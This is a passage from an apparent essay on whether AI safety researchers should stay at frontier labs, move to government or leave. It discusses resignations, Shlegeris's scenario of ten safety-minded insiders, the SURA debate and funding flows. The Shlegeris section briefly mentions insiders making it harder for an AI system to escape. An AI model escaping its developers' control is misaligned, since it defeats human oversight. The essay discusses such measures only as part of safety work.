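| The same, but retraining takes half the time left | 80 | 20 |
| Retraining takes a third, but a former insider does the work of 1.5 officials | 50 | 50 |
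| Developers have no leverage of their own, but officials need insiders | 33 | 67 |

Directing newcomers to governments is an easier way to change the split than moving experienced staff, because newcomers have no job to leave and need training wherever they go. If the weights are equal and 80 people already work at developers, the next 60 newcomers should all go to governments. Experienced staff could also spend six months in a ministry and then return, which would give officials recent knowledge without permanently taking people from the labs' safety teams.

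### People who have left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and that he left two months before his shares vested. His statement that the companies were "gambling with our lives" received more than 115 million views, and lawmakers began calling for regulation.

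Coxon's case is weak evidence that safety researchers should leave, because he worked on making models more capable, so his departure took nobody away from safety work. His resignation also succeeded partly because others stayed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, unlike earlier resignations, his drew public agreement from important staff still at Anthropic. One of them, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

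Timing also helped. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, Yglesias (2026) says he thought little of the resignation at first, but it became a huge national story after the attack on Hugging Face. A tenth resignation in a quiet month would probably get much less attention.

A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, accepted that employees have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship.

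Bengio doubted that enough regulation would arrive in time, even with companies requesting it, and hoped that people would join organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. His argument supports leaving developers but undermines the idea that governments are the best place to go. LawZero would also have to build something useful before the labs' systems become uncontrollable, which is a difficult deadline for a much smaller organisation.

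The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, was known for technical research on alignment. By 2024 it had turned mainly to policy and public communication because technical work seemed intractable, a reason that would apply even if developers kept their leverage for another 20 years. Herd, who doesn't speak for MIRI, writes in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that he thinks its researchers put the chance of disaster at about 99 per cent. In his view, they want to stop research on human-level AI altogether and know they will probably fail, but consider every other strategy worse.

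Benton's move from Anthropic to METR keeps more of the benefits of staying. METR can use what he knows about a lab's safety work, and Anthropic no longer pays his salary. But METR can see inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic lets it, so his new employer is independent but lacks lasting leverage.

### The case for staying

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines ten employees who are concerned about misalignment at a company that is in a great hurry and whose leaders don't take the risk very seriously. The ten have little political influence and perhaps 3 per cent of the company's compute, so their safety measures must require few resources and not obstruct anyone's work. They could still gather evidence of danger, make it harder for an AI system to escape, and use research from people outside the company.

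Shlegeris thinks ten safety staff at a company are much better than none, and he usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where many people would try to implement reasonable safety techniques, so one more makes less difference. Similarly, in the square-root model, an eleventh person adds about three times as much as a hundred-and-first.

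Some commenters thought Shlegeris had overestimated what ten people could do. One, drawing on experience at Google, said almost every useful safety measure affects other people's work. The same commenter guessed the team would get 0.3 per cent of the compute, a tenth of Shlegeris's figure, but thought it could still do useful work with that. Others warned that a company might keep its teams from sharing information or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment. The inside team would then lack the access or the numbers that make staying worthwhile.

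In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) makes a broader case for staying. "SURA" is his name for the view that companies, employees and countries should stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but if that fails, he wants the safety-minded companies to agree on a pause among themselves and use their lead over everyone else to work on alignment. If the employees who care most about safety had already left, those companies would have worse alignment teams and might not pause at all.

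In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that this fallback requires the "good" companies to race ahead first. He considers the plan practically the same as an openly nationalistic one, in which the good side hurries to build dangerous AI before the bad side does. Every company can believe that it is the good one, and if they all act on that belief, they all go faster. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) records Alexander's reply that his first choice was a pause by everyone and his second was a pause among safety-minded companies.

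Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that the world should prepare both for a global pause and for its failure, but doesn't think this settles what any one person should do. The same is true of the allocation model, which recommends a split for 100 people. Whether a particular person should move depends on where the other 99 already are and who is best suited to which job. Mowshowitz also thinks that quitting while raising the alarm plainly works, and that in moderation it may improve the fallback if a pause fails.

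Under SURA, as Alexander defines it, employees should quit whether they work on alignment or on making models more capable. But losing someone who makes models more capable may slow the lab slightly without reducing its safety work, while losing an alignment researcher reduces safety work and may hardly slow the lab. The case for leaving is therefore much stronger for pretraining researchers like Coxon than for the ten people Shlegeris describes.

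A lab could also move staff to safety work without anyone resigning. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop its capability research, reassign those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others don't stop in response. Its safety team would grow without hiring anyone away from government.

### Where people and money go

The evidence on whether too many people work with developers is mostly anecdotal. Douglas (2026) argues in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that careers and funding draw people towards the labs. He says that Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder of AI safety, once made one of its largest grants to get a seat on OpenAI's board but has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. He has also heard of people applying for safety fellowships mainly to get a lab job quickly, and of people who are reluctant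 to antagonise Anthropic.

New funding may strengthen this tendency, because much of it comes from Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation. Donors whose wealth depends on a lab's share price may be less willing to pay for work that could lower it. However, Douglas doesn't count how many people work in each place, and his "inside game" includes people outside the labs who try to influence them through cooperation, which could include a trusted adviser in government.

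Governments have started to fund alternatives. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work in October 2026, at least 20 times the yearly budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. If that centre is understaffed partly because it is underfunded, its leverage won't help much until somebody pays for more staff.

Funders can change the balance faster than researchers can, because researchers who move need retraining and money doesn't. In the model with equal weights, a year of retraining reduced the best number of people to move from 30 to 14, but a funder with $100 million split 80 to 20 could still move the full $30 million. The funder would do better to spend it on training newcomers and on short placements for insiders than on paying experienced alignment researchers to leave teams of ten.
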